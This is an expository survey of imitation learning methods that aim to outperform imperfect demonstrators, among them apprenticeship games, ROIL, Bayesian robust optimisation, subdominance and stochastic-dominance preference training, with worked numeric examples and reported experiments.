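DROIL scores the learner on how closely it follows the demonstrator, so the learner gets no credit for doing better. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) sets up a game that rewards the learner for outperforming the demonstrator. The learner picks a policy, and the adversary picks the reward function rather than the demonstrator's policy, as it does in DROIL. The learner's payoff is its advantage, the amount by which its value exceeds the demonstrator's under that reward.

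The reward is again a weighted sum of known features. If μ_D is the demonstrator's vector of feature expectations, the learner looks for the policy that achieves

v\* = max over π of min over w in W of w·(μ(π) − μ_D)

where W is the set of weights the designer considers possible. Syed and Schapire use non-negative weights that add up to 1. The designer therefore has to know the sign of every feature, so that more of it is never worse if everything else stays the same. Speed might qualify on a motorway, while collisions have to enter as "no collision".

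If the true weights are in W, the learner's value is at least the demonstrator's plus v\*. The margin v\* is never negative, because the learner can always copy the demonstrator.

### Two features and two alternatives

Suppose a demonstrator has feature expectations (0.5, 0.5), and the learner can copy the demonstrator, follow policy A or policy B, or mix them.

| Policy | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Smallest advantage, signs known | Smallest advantage, signs unknown |
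|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the demonstrator | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| A one time in eight, otherwise B | 0.6375 | 0.6375 | 0.1375 | −0.1375 |

When the signs are known, the adversary puts all the weight on the feature where the learner gains least. Policy A gains 0.4 on feature 1 but loses 0.3 on feature 2, so its worst case is a loss of 0.3. Policy B gains at least 0.1 on both. Playing A one time in eight and B the rest of the time raises the guaranteed gain to 0.1375, with equal gains on both features. Playing A more often would reduce the gain on feature 2. The best mixture depends on the units used for each feature. If the designer doubles every number for feature 2, the learner should play A 23% of the time.

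If the signs are unknown, W contains all weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The mixture that guaranteed a gain of 0.1375 can then lose 0.1375, because feature 1 might be harmful. The best guarantee is zero, and the learner achieves it by matching the demonstrator. This is true whenever W contains the negative of each of its members, since an advantage under w is an equal disadvantage under −w. Syed and Schapire point out that listing each feature together with its negative has this effect, and recommend doing so for features whose sign is uncertain.

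The minimax theorem gives a more general condition. If W is closed, bounded and convex, the adversary can equally well choose first, so

v\* = min over w in W of [ max over π of w·μ(π) − w·μ_D ]

The bracketed term is the demonstrator's shortfall from the optimum under w. The learner can be certain of beating the demonstrator only if the demonstrator is suboptimal under every reward in W. The example with known signs meets this condition, since the smallest shortfall is 0.1375, at w = (5/8, 3/8). The learner cannot establish the condition from demonstrations alone, because a reward of zero makes every demonstrator optimal. It also needs outside knowledge of what is good.

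### Solving the game by adjusting the weights

Syed and Schapire's algorithm, MWAL, starts with equal weights on all features. It repeatedly finds the best policy for the current weights, then lowers the relative weight of features on which this policy beats the demonstrator by a lot. It returns an equal mixture of all the policies it found. In the example, each round in which B is best shifts some weight towards feature 1, until A becomes best for one round and shifts the weight back. One round of A undoes seven rounds of B, so the final mixture uses A one time in eight.

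The number of rounds needed grows as log k, where k is the number of features, whereas the bound for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm grows roughly as k log k. Going from 10 features to 1,000 triples the number of rounds needed and multiplies Abbeel and Ng's bound by 300.

They tested MWAL in a simple driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove at top speed and collided 1.1 times per second. Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm reproduced this rate, while MWAL drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. A second demonstrator drove slowly, hitting cars and leaving the road on purpose. The projection algorithm copied this behaviour, but MWAL drove at medium speed without colliding or leaving the road.

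MWAL can also run without demonstrations, by setting μ_D to zero. In the simulator, this gave the same speed, collision rate and off-road rate as learning from the bad demonstrator. The improvement over that demonstrator therefore seems to have come entirely from the signs of the features.

### A linear program and its ties

Syed and colleagues later showed that a single linear program, LPAL, solves the same game. It maximises a number B over all occupancy measures that satisfy the flow constraints, subject to

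B ≤ μᵢ(π) − μ_D,ᵢ for every feature i

On a 48 × 48 grid with 2,304 features, it took 11 seconds, compared with 1,128 for the fastest version of MWAL. But it did worse with suboptimal demonstrators. In another driving test, each demonstrator was optimal for one feature and mediocre on the other two. Averaged over random true weights, the policies had these values:

| Demonstrator's strength | Demonstrator | LPAL | MWAL |
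|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

Each demonstrator was optimal for one feature, so no policy could beat it on that feature, and v\* was zero in all three cases. Any policy that did at least as well as the demonstrator on every feature therefore solved the linear program, no matter how much better it did on the other two. Syed and colleagues suggest that LPAL chooses poorly among these policies.

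The two-feature example has a similar tie if only the sign of feature 1 is known. The best guarantee is zero. Copying the demonstrator achieves it, and so does playing A 40% of the time and B 60%, which gives (0.72, 0.5). This mixture matches the demonstrator on feature 2, whose sign is unknown, and exceeds it on feature 1, which is known to be good. A designer could find the mixture with a second linear program that maximises feature 1 among all policies with the best guarantee.

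The guarantee of at least zero also assumes that the learner can copy the demonstrator. If only A and B are available and the signs are unknown, the best guarantee is −0.1375. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) keeps Syed and Schapire's game but lets the demonstrator's policy lie outside the set the learner can represent, and looks for a policy that performs well under any reward in a given class.

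### Demonstrations of mixed quality

The game compares the learner with the demonstrators' average, which makes it less sensitive to a poor demonstration than feature matching. In the earlier example, the three demonstrations have costs (1, 3), (3, 1) and (6, 6), and no behaviour can have a total cost below 4. Their average is about (3.33, 3.33). A learner that maximises its smallest advantage over this average chooses (2, 2), which is about 1.33 lower on each cost, so it avoids the poor demonstrator's mistakes.

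If the poor demonstration is (3, 9) instead, the learner chooses (1, 3). The total is still 4, but the outlier has shifted the trade-off towards more of the second cost. A demonstrator who cares mainly about that cost would prefer (3, 1). Ziebart and colleagues object more generally that when quality varies widely, beating the average does not guarantee good performance relative to the best demonstrations. Their alternative, subdominance, takes a separate worst case for each demonstration.

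### ROIL

Syed and Schapire's game relies on the demonstrator's average features, which a log misstates if it contains some states too often. ROIL, the method of Doko and colleagues, uses only the recorded actions. A policy is consistent with the log if it takes the recorded action in every recorded state, and it may do anything elsewhere. The learner chooses a consistent policy π. The adversary chooses the reward and also a worst-case demonstrator π_D from the consistent policies. The learner minimises its worst-case regret, here the amount by which its value falls short of the demonstrator's:

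min over π of max over π_D and w of w·(μ(π_D) − μ(π))

The adversary's two choices multiply each other, which would normally make the problem hard. But for any fixed pair of policies, the regret is linear in w, so the worst weights lie at a corner of W. Doko and colleagues allow positive and negative weights and require their absolute values to sum to at most 1. With k features, W therefore has 2k corners, each of which puts a weight of 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the rest.

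At each corner, an ordinary planning problem gives the highest total hᵢ or the lowest total lᵢ of feature i that a consistent policy can achieve. The worst-case regret of π is therefore

max over i of max( hᵢ − μᵢ(π), μᵢ(π) − lᵢ )

and one more linear program finds the policy that minimises it. If one feature can range from 2 to 10 and another from 0 to 2, ROIL chooses a policy with 6 on the first feature, and its worst-case regret is 4. The value of the second feature then makes no difference, because its regret can never exceed 2.

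The feature expectations of the consistent policies form a convex region, and ROIL picks its Chebyshev centre, the point whose distance to the farthest point of the region is smallest. The distance between two points is their largest difference on any feature. Each newly recorded state can shrink the region. Once the log covers every state, only the demonstrator's policy is left and ROIL recovers it exactly, no matter how often each state appears.

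The experiments compared ROIL with LPAL and other methods on a 40 × 40 grid with up to 10,000 recorded state-action pairs. LPAL performed very well when the states came from the demonstrator's own trajectories, but it did not reliably improve with more data when a random policy chose the states and the demonstrator supplied only the actions. ROIL worked well in both settings, though it was overly cautious with small datasets. For consistency with ROIL, LPAL was run without known signs, which are the information that lets it beat a demonstrator. The demonstrator in these tests was optimal, however, so no method could have beaten it.

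### Keeping only rewards that make the demonstrator look good

ROIL can fail even if only one state is missing from the log. In Doko and colleagues' example, one action in the starting state leads to a place with a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to a place with a reward of −1. With γ = 0.9, the two actions have values of 9 and −9. The log contains only visits to the good place, which strongly suggests that the demonstrator chose it. But ROIL ignores how often states appear, and the log has no action for the starting state, so ROIL takes each action half the time, for a value of 0.

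One remedy is to consider only policies whose feature expectations are within some ε of those in the log. With this restriction, the method again depends on accurate state frequencies, as LPAL does, and has nearly the same error bound.

The other is to discard rewards under which the demonstrator looks bad. ROIL-P keeps w only if

w·μ̂ + τ ≥ max over π of w·μ(π)

where μ̂ is the log's estimate of the demonstrator's feature expectations and τ is the shortfall the designer allows. In the example, the only feature is the true reward and its weight w lies between −1 and 1. The log shows the demonstrator in the good place at every step, so μ̂ is 10. For a negative w, the demonstrator's apparent shortfall is 19|w|. If τ = 0, no negative weight passes, and the learner always chooses the good place. If τ = 1.9, weights down to −0.1 pass, and the learner chooses it 91% of the time. At τ = 19, every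 weight passes and the choice is even again.

In their experiments, they drew weights at random and set the cutoff τ so that 10% of them passed. This made ROIL much less cautious and significantly improved its performance. However, a cutoff chosen this way doesn't measure the demonstrator's skill, so it may discard the true reward if the demonstrator is poor.

Kim and colleagues, whose declared bounds work similarly, note that a constant reward always satisfies such bounds because it makes every policy optimal. A learner that took the worst case over all rewards satisfying the bounds would therefore have no guaranteed advantage, even over the worst demonstrator.

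Knowing the signs of the features can fill this gap. In the example with three demonstrations, we know both features are costs and their weights add up to 1, which excludes a constant reward. The declared bounds leave weights between 1/3 and 2/3 on the first cost. A learner with costs (2, 2) is at most 0.67 units from optimal, while the poor demonstrator with costs (6, 6) is at least 4 units away.

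### When the recorded actions are wrong

ROIL does not assume that the demonstrator is optimal, but it has to copy the demonstrator's recorded actions. Suppose a driver takes the wrong turn 5% of the time, at random, and the log contains one turn from each of 100 junctions. About five of these turns will be wrong. ROIL will repeat those five mistakes every time it reaches the junctions, whereas the driver would probably turn correctly on the next trip. More coverage makes this worse, because ROIL can no longer choose its own action in each newly recorded state.

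If the log contains two different actions for the same state, no policy can always take both, so no policy is consistent by ROIL's definition. ROIL's linear program, however, forbids only the actions that nobody recorded in that state. If the correct action was recorded 90 times and a wrong one 10 times, every mixture of the two counts as consistent, even though one is nine times as common. Doko and colleagues propose an extension for random demonstrators, which keeps the learner's action frequencies within some tolerance of the recorded ones. The learner therefore reproduces the demonstrator's error rate to within that tolerance.

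Discarding rewards does not help in either case, because the restriction on the learner's actions stays in place.

### Weighing rewards by their probability

A strict worst case gives an absurd reward as much influence as a plausible one, as long as both are in the set. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, give the example of a robot that avoids a new patch of red flooring because it could be lava. Their method, BROIL, starts from a posterior distribution instead, which gives the probability of each reward after seeing the demonstrations. It then chooses the policy that maximises

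λ E[ψ] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α[ψ]

Here ψ is either the policy's value or its advantage over the demonstrator, and it is random because the reward is. The conditional value at risk, CVaR_α, is the average of ψ over the worst fraction 1 − α of the posterior. The learner optimizes only the mean of ψ when λ = 1 and only CVaR_α when λ = 0.

In the two-feature example, suppose the posterior assigns probability 0.6 to weights (1, 0), 0.3 to (0, 1) and 0.1 to (0, −1). Let ψ be the advantage and α = 0.8, so the tail is the worst fifth of the distribution.

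| Policy | Mean advantage | Average in the worst fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the demonstrator | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| A 40% of the time, otherwise B | 0.132 | 0 |
| A | 0.18 | −0.30 |

The best choice is the mixture of A and B for λ between 0 and about 0.86, and A for larger λ. The learner can improve on the demonstrator because the posterior assigns probability 1 to feature 1 being good. Known signs played the same role in Syed and Schapire's game.

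CVaR can be written as a maximum over one extra number σ:

CVaR_α[ψ] = max over σ of σ − E[ (σ − ψ)₊ ] / (1 − α)

Since value is linear in the occupancy measure, the problem is again a linear program. With 3,600 states, solving it took about two minutes on a laptop. This excludes the time to sample the posterior, which usually involves solving a planning problem for every sample.

In one test, Brown and colleagues used a grid with white and red cells and a single demonstration that stayed on white. The demonstration didn't show how bad red was or what to do in one corner of the grid. When ψ was the advantage over the demonstrator, the most cautious BROIL policy avoided red entirely. When ψ was the value, the most cautious policy took a shortcut through one red cell, because white cells probably had negative reward too. BROIL had a better mean and tail than MaxEnt IRL and a version of LPAL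 without known signs. But Brown and colleagues measured the mean and tail under the same posterior that BROIL uses to optimise its policy, which favours BROIL.

### The noise model inside the posterior

To compute a posterior from demonstrations, the learner needs the probability of each recorded action under each candidate reward. BROIL's experiments get these probabilities from the Boltzmann model, with its reliability parameter β, and how the method treats errors depends on this assumption.

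Suppose a state has two actions and two equally likely rewards, one of which makes action 1 better by one unit and the other makes action 2 better by one unit. Each recording of action 1 multiplies the odds of the first reward by exp(β). With β = 1, nine recordings of action 1 and one of action 2 give odds of about 3,000 to 1 that action 1 is better, so the posterior corrects for the recording of action 2 if it was a mistake.

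If a biased demonstrator takes the wrong action all ten times, the odds in favour of the wrong reward are about 22,000 to 1. The correct reward then makes up less than a thousandth of the worst 5% of the posterior, so it has almost no effect even on a learner with λ = 0. Caution about the tail helps when the posterior is spread across different rewards, but here it is concentrated on the wrong one.

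The choice of β also matters. Brown and colleagues used β = 10, and in one state of their grid the robust policy chose a different action from the demonstrated one because, they explain, this β allows for occasional errors in the demonstrations. With a much larger β, the policy copied every demonstrated action. BROIL accepts any posterior, including one from a method designed for a small number of bad demonstrations, though Brown and colleagues do not describe BROIL itself as robust to bad demonstrations.

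### Larger tasks and ranked demonstrations

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, extended BROIL to continuous tasks with unknown dynamics. Their algorithm, PG-BROIL, runs the current policy, scores the same trajectories under every sampled reward and finds the rewards in the tail. It then adjusts the policy, giving each reward a weight proportional to its probability times

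λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) if the reward is in the tail, and λ otherwise

With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.95, an equally likely reward counts 21 times as much if it is in the tail.

For imitation, they inferred the posterior from pairs of demonstrations in which a person had marked the better one. The ranking gives the learner outside knowledge of what is good, so even a poor demonstration can be useful as the worse half of a pair. In the main test, a simulated robot had to learn from three ranked pairs to collect litter and stay out of a grey border region.

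| Method | Litter collected | Steps in grey region |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Generative adversarial imitation | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Best policy for the mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 |

The third row is the most informative comparison, because that method used the same posterior as PG-BROIL. Under the posterior's mean reward, being in the white central region was worth about as much as collecting litter, so the robot gained little by collecting any. PG-BROIL also accounted for rewards that penalised the white region, under which the robot could do well only by collecting litter. However, its result is for the best of several values of λ, and a designer could not have picked that value this way without the true reward.

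PG-BROIL also did well on an Atari boxing game, learning from three ranked pairs of suboptimal demonstrations. It scored 23.9, while no other method scored above 1.7. As with litter collection, PG-BROIL's score is for the best λ, and it is an average over only three training runs.

Javed and colleagues explain how a cautious learner can still outperform its demonstrator when ψ is the advantage. It reduces risk by matching the demonstrator on features whose value is uncertain, and it can do better on features where posterior uncertainty is low. The mixture of A and B in the two-feature example does both. They also found that training could become unstable when λ was close to 0. In one navigation task, the policy trained with λ = 0 had a worse mean and a worse tail than the one trained with λ = 0.2.

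These methods need an accurate estimate of the posterior's tail as well as of the mean reward. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) approximates the posterior and trains one policy for the mean and another for the worst tenth. Under the true reward, its policies did only slightly worse than those from a reference method, ValueWalk. But the cautious policy fell behind its ValueWalk counterpart on the worst tenth, which suggests that the approximation is less accurate in the tail. The optimal policy for the true reward also scored poorly on the worst tenth, because it did not avoid states whose rewards were still uncertain. A sufficiently cautious learner would therefore reject the best policy until it had more evidence about those states.

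## Outperforming each demonstration instead of matching the average

In 2022, Ziebart and colleagues proposed that an imitator should do at least as well as each demonstration on every cost feature, a stricter aim than beating the demonstrators' average. The demonstrators need not be near-optimal, follow a noise model or even share goals. However, every feature has to be a cost, meaning that less of it is never worse if the others stay the same.

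One trajectory Pareto dominates another if it is no worse on any feature. For a learner's trajectory ξ and a demonstration ξ̃, this means

fₖ(ξ) ≤ fₖ(ξ̃) for every cost feature k

Multiplying each feature's inequality by a non-negative weight and adding the results shows that the learner's total cost is no higher than the demonstration's. This holds for any non-negative weights, even if they are unknown and differ between demonstrators. If the learner is worse on even one feature, the guarantee fails, because a demonstrator might care only about that feature.

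Ziebart and colleagues call the share of demonstrations that a learner dominates its superhuman percentile. Ideally this would be 100%, but that is often impossible. In the earlier example with demonstrations (1, 3), (3, 1) and (6, 6), a learner would need costs of at most (1, 1) to dominate all three, but no behaviour has a total cost below 4. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the set of behaviours that dominate every demonstration shrinks as demonstrations are added and can become empty.

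### Measuring how far the learner falls short

Subdominance measures how far a trajectory is from dominating a demonstration by a margin. In its summed form it is

D(ξ, ξ̃) = Σₖ ( αₖ [fₖ(ξ) − fₖ(ξ̃)] + βₖ )₊

where the subscript + again replaces negative values with zero. The slope αₖ sets how much each unit of feature k counts, and βₖ is the margin. A feature's term reaches zero only when the learner is ahead by at least βₖ/αₖ. Another version takes the largest term instead of the sum.

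Suppose all slopes and margins are 1 and the learner has costs (2, 2). Against a demonstration with costs (1, 3), the first feature contributes 2 − 1 + 1 = 2 and the second contributes 2 − 3 + 1 = 0, for a total of 2. By symmetry, a demonstration with costs (3, 1) also contributes 2. Against (6, 6), each term would be 2 − 6 + 1 = −3, but negative terms count as 0, so the demonstration contributes 0.

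Once the learner is ahead of a demonstration by the full margin on every feature, that demonstration no longer affects training, because its contribution stays at zero under small changes in the learner's behaviour. If (6, 6) became (60, 60), the demonstrators' average would rise sharply but the subdominance wouldn't change.

A distance measure treats the poor demonstration very differently. Ziebart and colleagues prove that, without a margin, the weighted distance between two trajectories, Σ αₖ|fₖ(ξ) − fₖ(ξ̃)|, equals the demonstration's extra cost plus twice the learner's subdominance. The distance from the learner at (2, 2) to the poor demonstration at (6, 6) is 8, all of it the demonstration's extra cost. The distance to the demonstration at (1, 3) is 2, which comes entirely from a subdominance of 1, counted twice, because the two total costs are equal. Minimising subdominance leaves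 out the demonstration's extra cost.

### A separate worst case for each demonstration

Summed subdominance without a margin is also a worst case over unknown rewards. Suppose an adversary picks weights wₖ between 0 and αₖ to make the learner look as bad as possible compared with one demonstration. The learner's suboptimality, meaning its extra cost, is

Σₖ wₖ [fₖ(ξ) − fₖ(ξ̃)]

Each weight appears in only one term, so the adversary can choose the weights one at a time. If the learner is worse on feature k, the best choice is wₖ = αₖ. If the learner is better, it is wₖ = 0. The maximum is therefore

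Σₖ αₖ ( fₖ(ξ) − fₖ(ξ̃) )₊

which is D(ξ, ξ̃) with every βₖ set to zero.

In Syed and Schapire's game, the adversary picks one set of weights for comparing the learner with the demonstrations' average, but here it may pick new weights for each demonstration. At (2, 2), the learner beats the three demonstrations' average of about (3.33, 3.33) on both costs, so no non-negative weights make it worse than the average. But weights of (1, 0) make it 1 unit worse than (1, 3), and weights of (0, 1) make it 1 unit worse than (3, 1). When the learner minimises subdominance, its large lead over the poor demonstration does not offset these shortfalls.

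### A reckless demonstration

A demonstration that is poor overall can still influence the learner. Suppose a reckless demonstrator rushes through the task with costs (0.5, 9). If the costs matter equally, the total of 9.5 is more than twice that of either good demonstration. Yet this demonstration contributes 2 − 0.5 + 1 = 2.5 to the subdominance of a learner at (2, 2), more than any other demonstration.

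The table gives total subdominance at three points on the limit f₁ + f₂ = 4, with all slopes and margins held at 1.

| Demonstrations | Learner at (2, 2) | Learner at (1, 3) | Learner at (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3), (3, 1), (6, 6) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| (1, 3), (3, 1), (3, 9) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| The first three and one (0.5, 9) | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| The first three and two (0.5, 9) | 9 | 8 | 7 |

The outlier (3, 9), which distorted the result of MaxEnt IRL and shifted the learner in Syed and Schapire's game, does no harm here. But one reckless demonstration removes the reason to prefer (2, 2), and a second moves the learner to (0, 4), where the second cost is as high as the limit allows.

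This is sensible if the demonstrator was driving an ambulance and cared mostly about time, but not if they were careless. The features are the same in both cases, so subdominance removes the influence of errors that increase every cost, but not of errors that reduce one cost and increase another.

The first row also shows that low subdominance and a high superhuman percentile are different goals. A learner at (2, 2) dominates only (6, 6), one demonstration in three. A learner at (1, 3) dominates two in three, counting the one it equals, but has higher subdominance because it is far behind (3, 1) on the second cost. Ziebart and colleagues prove that minimising subdominance also maximises the percentile, a form of Fisher consistency, under ideal conditions: unlimited data, the version of subdominance that uses only the largest term, and freedom to replace each feature by any increasing function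 of it.

### Training and generalisation

The 2022 method learns weights for a cost function and repeats four steps:

1. Plan the lowest-cost trajectory under the current weights.
2. Find the demonstrations that this trajectory does not beat by the full margin on some feature. These are the support vectors.
3. Raise a feature's slope when the trajectory beats a support vector on it, and lower the slope when it loses.
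4. Raise the cost weights of the features that still contribute to subdominance.

The margins stay at 1 because setting all the slopes to zero would otherwise give a perfect score. With the margins, zero slopes leave a penalty of 1 per feature for every demonstration. If the learner is worse than the demonstrations' average on a feature, zero can still be the best slope, and that feature then stops influencing training. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest starting from a policy that is already reasonable.

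The support vectors also give an estimate of performance on new demonstrations. If we remove a demonstration that is not a support vector and retrain, the solution stays the same and still dominates that demonstration. The learner can therefore fail to dominate a held-out demonstration only if it was a support vector. With S support vectors among N demonstrations, the learner dominates on average at least a fraction 1 − S/N of new ones, which is 85% for 30 support vectors among 200 demonstrations. This bound holds if new demonstrations come from the same population and training finds the best solution. A large group of reckless demonstrators would add support vectors and weaken the guarantee.

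### Moving a cursor to a target

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on recordings of 20 people who each performed 300 pointing tasks. In each task, they moved a cursor to a circle with a radius of 10, 20 or 40 pixels, at least 200 pixels from the start. The researchers trained on 200 tasks and tested on the other 100.

They used six cost features: squared distance, speed and acceleration, each measured along the line to the target and across it, and summed over time. They also used a relative version of subdominance, which divides the learner's feature by the demonstration's, so that long movements would not count more than short ones.

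The new method's learned trajectories dominated 78% of the test demonstrations. MaxEnt IRL's trajectories dominated 50%, or 72% after the researchers cleaned the training data by dropping the slowest demonstrations. Cleaning gradually made the new method worse because it removed support vectors that resembled the test data, and MaxEnt IRL overtook the new method when the researchers removed 70% or more of the training data. But when they cleaned the test data in the same way, the new method stayed ahead at every level of cleaning.

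The new method was also less sensitive to small samples. On average, the trajectory learned from a single task had a 1.03% higher cost than the one learned from all 200 tasks, compared with 3.68% higher for MaxEnt IRL.

In these results, "superhuman" means that for 78% of the test demonstrations, the learner was at least as good on all six features. No non-negative weighting of the features would therefore make any of those demonstrations better than the learner's behavior. *Superhuman Fairness* (Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart, 2023) shows that when dominance is strict, at most 22% of people could score 78% against the others, and far fewer if many of them are better than their peers on some features and worse on others. Some people might still score as high as the learner, so the result does not show that it beat the best people.

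Three of the six comparisons were also easy. A computer can move the cursor in a straight line, so it beats almost everyone on sideways distance, speed and acceleration. The hard part was reaching the target quickly while keeping the speed down. Finally, the superhuman percentile is close to what the new method optimises, whereas MaxEnt IRL is designed to explain the demonstrations. The experiment shows that the new method achieves its aim on real human data, but nobody asked the participants which trajectories they preferred.

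### Which features, and in which direction

As in Syed and Schapire's game, the designer has to know the sign of every feature. Following distance, for example, has no single sign, because very short and very long distances are both bad. If the designer lists such a feature as both a cost and a benefit, the learner dominates a demonstration only if it matches the feature exactly. With no margin and equal slopes, the two terms add up to α|f(ξ) − f(ξ̃)|, and the median of the demonstrated values minimises the total over all demonstrations. The learner is still less sensitive to outliers than one that matches the mean, but it is no longer trained to improve on the demonstrators on that feature.

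The feature list also has to be complete. If a taxi's only features are time and fuel, the learner can dominate every human driver and still make the passengers sick. But adding features as a precaution makes demonstrations harder to dominate. If a learner beats 90% of demonstrations on each of ten independent features, it dominates only about 35% of them (0.9¹⁰).

Memarrast and colleagues ran into these limits when they applied subdominance to fair decision-making. Their classifiers predicted people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend, and the cost features were the error rate and three measures of unfairness between groups. The demonstrations were sets of decisions made by existing algorithms. In some tests, those algorithms were trained on data where 20% of the outcomes and group labels were wrong. On these noisy demonstrations, the new classifier outperformed 100% of the income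 demonstrations and 98% of the reoffending ones on all four measures. The highest figures for other methods were 86% and 88%.

However, the percentile measures performance relative to the demonstrators, and adding noise made them easier to dominate. Memarrast and colleagues acknowledge that the method ignores any kind of fairness not on the list and assumes well-intentioned decision-makers. If the decision-makers are strongly biased, a classifier can be fairer than all of them on every measure and still be unfair. Memarrast and colleagues also expect directly optimising the right trade-off to work better when somebody can specify it.

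### Learning acceptable behaviour without a cost function

The cursor method has to plan an optimal trajectory after every change in the weights, which is impractical for many robots. Shah and colleagues' method, Minimally Subdominant Focused Imitation (MinSubFI), trains a policy directly instead. It builds on their account of satisficing. If the learner dominates a demonstration, the learner's cost is no higher than the demonstration's under that demonstrator's weights, so the demonstrator would find the learner's behavior acceptable too. This holds without estimating the weights or the threshold.

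MinSubFI runs the current policy π, calculates each trajectory's average subdominance over the demonstrations, D(ξ), and uses it as a penalty for reinforcement learning. The gradient is

∇ E[D(ξ)] = E[ D(ξ) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the policy's parameters. Moving the parameters against this gradient makes actions from trajectories with high subdominance less likely. This needs trials in the environment but no model of its transition probabilities. An offline version uses only the recorded trajectories and reweights them by how likely they are under the current policy. Shah and colleagues use its result as the starting point for online training.

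A third version compares short parts of trajectories, called snippets. A pilot may approach the landing site well and then crash. The whole flight is easy to dominate, so the learner gains nothing from comparison with it, but the approach may still be hard to beat. The method starts the learner from a random state in the demonstration, divides what follows into snippets, and trains on the pairs of snippets where the learner falls furthest short of the demonstration.

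Shah and colleagues tested MinSubFI on balancing a pole on a cart, landing a lunar module and controlling three simulated walking or running robots. For each task they used 100 demonstrations from a deliberately suboptimal policy. They also recorded non-experts landing the module with a game controller. The table compares MinSubFI with behavioural cloning, two adversarial methods and two versions of T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked demonstrations. It lists average returns under the true reward, which the learner never saw.

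| Task | Demonstrations | Best other method | Online MinSubFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 116 | 200 | 198 |
| Lunar module | 113 | 256 | 268 |
| Hopper | 858 | 2,657 | 1,470 |
| HalfCheetah | 686 | 1,595 | 1,591 |
| Walker | 891 | 526 | 1,688 |
| Lunar module, human pilots | 173 | −75 | 193 |

Online MinSubFI was the only method to beat the demonstrations' average on every task. Its result with human pilots is the most relevant to real mistakes, but it is fragile because it averages three training runs and the other four versions of MinSubFI, including the two that use snippets, scored between −487 and 6.

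Another test used only the worst 60% to 90% of the synthetic demonstrations. MinSubFI generally held up better than the other methods tested, although T-REX did exceptionally well on HalfCheetah.

They also divided how often each learner dominated a demonstration by how often one demonstration dominated another. Online MinSubFI's ratio was above 1 on all five synthetic tasks, ranging from 1.03 on the lunar module to 2.64 on the pole. A high ratio doesn't guarantee a good policy. Generative adversarial imitation had a ratio of 6.40 on the hopper but a lower return than the demonstrations. A version of MinSubFI that learned its own three features from demonstrations labelled acceptable or unacceptable had the best ratio on the lunar module, 2.24, with an average return of −269.

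Shah and colleagues describe one way that the features can fail to match the task. Suppose every step costs 10 until the learner succeeds. A demonstration that succeeds after four steps costs 40 and a slower success costs 60, but a trajectory that fails after three steps costs only 30, so it dominates the demonstration. They prevent this by adding a fixed cost for each step by which a trajectory falls short of a set length, so the designer again has to supply information about the task that is missing from the demonstrations.

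### Matching distributions instead of compromising

When good demonstrations conflict, low subdominance favours a compromise between them. Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance*, instead want the learner to support several distinct ways of doing a task. One distribution of rewards stochastically dominates another if, for every threshold, it is at least as likely to reach it. They require this dominance to hold across a range of reward functions.

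If we keep only the two good demonstrations, (1, 3) and (3, 1), and only the first cost matters, half of the demonstrations cost 1 and half cost 3. A learner that always produces (2, 2) has the same average cost but never achieves a cost of 1, so its cost distribution does not dominate that of the demonstrations. A learner that produces (1, 3) half the time and (3, 1) the other half does dominate, and would do so for any non-negative weights on the two costs.

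To compare the two sets of trajectories, Farajzadeh and colleagues use optimal transport, which pairs the members of one distribution with those of another at the lowest total cost. For example, the cost of a pair can be its subdominance without a margin. The mixed learner can then pair each of its trajectories with an identical demonstration at zero cost, while each pair for the learner at (2, 2) has a cost of 1. If every pair has zero cost, each demonstration is paired with a trajectory that is at least as good, which is enough for stochastic dominance under any non-negative weights. In *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*, Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues use a related link between transport and dominance to compare outcomes scored on several measures.

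Pairing also limits the damage from the reckless demonstration. If it makes up a quarter of the data, the learner can pair it with (0.5, 3.5) in a quarter of its trajectories and leave the rest unchanged. However, dominance alone does not require the learner to improve on a poor demonstration, since the trajectory paired with (6, 6) may itself be (6, 6).

Wu, Zhao and Wu, in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also penalise violations of stochastic dominance, but learn a distribution over rewards as well as a policy. They aim to capture the demonstrator's attitude to risk, which comparing averages misses.

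### Improving a policy for every user

The same idea applies when people rank a policy's outputs instead of demonstrating the task. Training on such rankings usually assumes that everyone shares one reward function and that disagreements are noise, so a majority can override everyone else. Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues had already used stochastic dominance to train language models, by making the rewards of preferred answers dominate those of rejected ones. In *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*, Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026) look for changes that no user would object to.

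Their method, SDPO, treats a new policy as an improvement for a user if its expected reward is at least as high as the old policy's under every reward function consistent with that user's ranking. Suppose one user ranks three outputs A, B, C from best to worst, and another ranks them B, A, C. Moving probability from C to A or B cannot lower the expected reward for either user. Moving it between A and B could lower it for one of them, so SDPO does not do this. In training, SDPO goes through the users in random order and moves probability to each user's favourite output from outputs that every user ranks below it. It then adjusts the policy towards the resulting probabilities.

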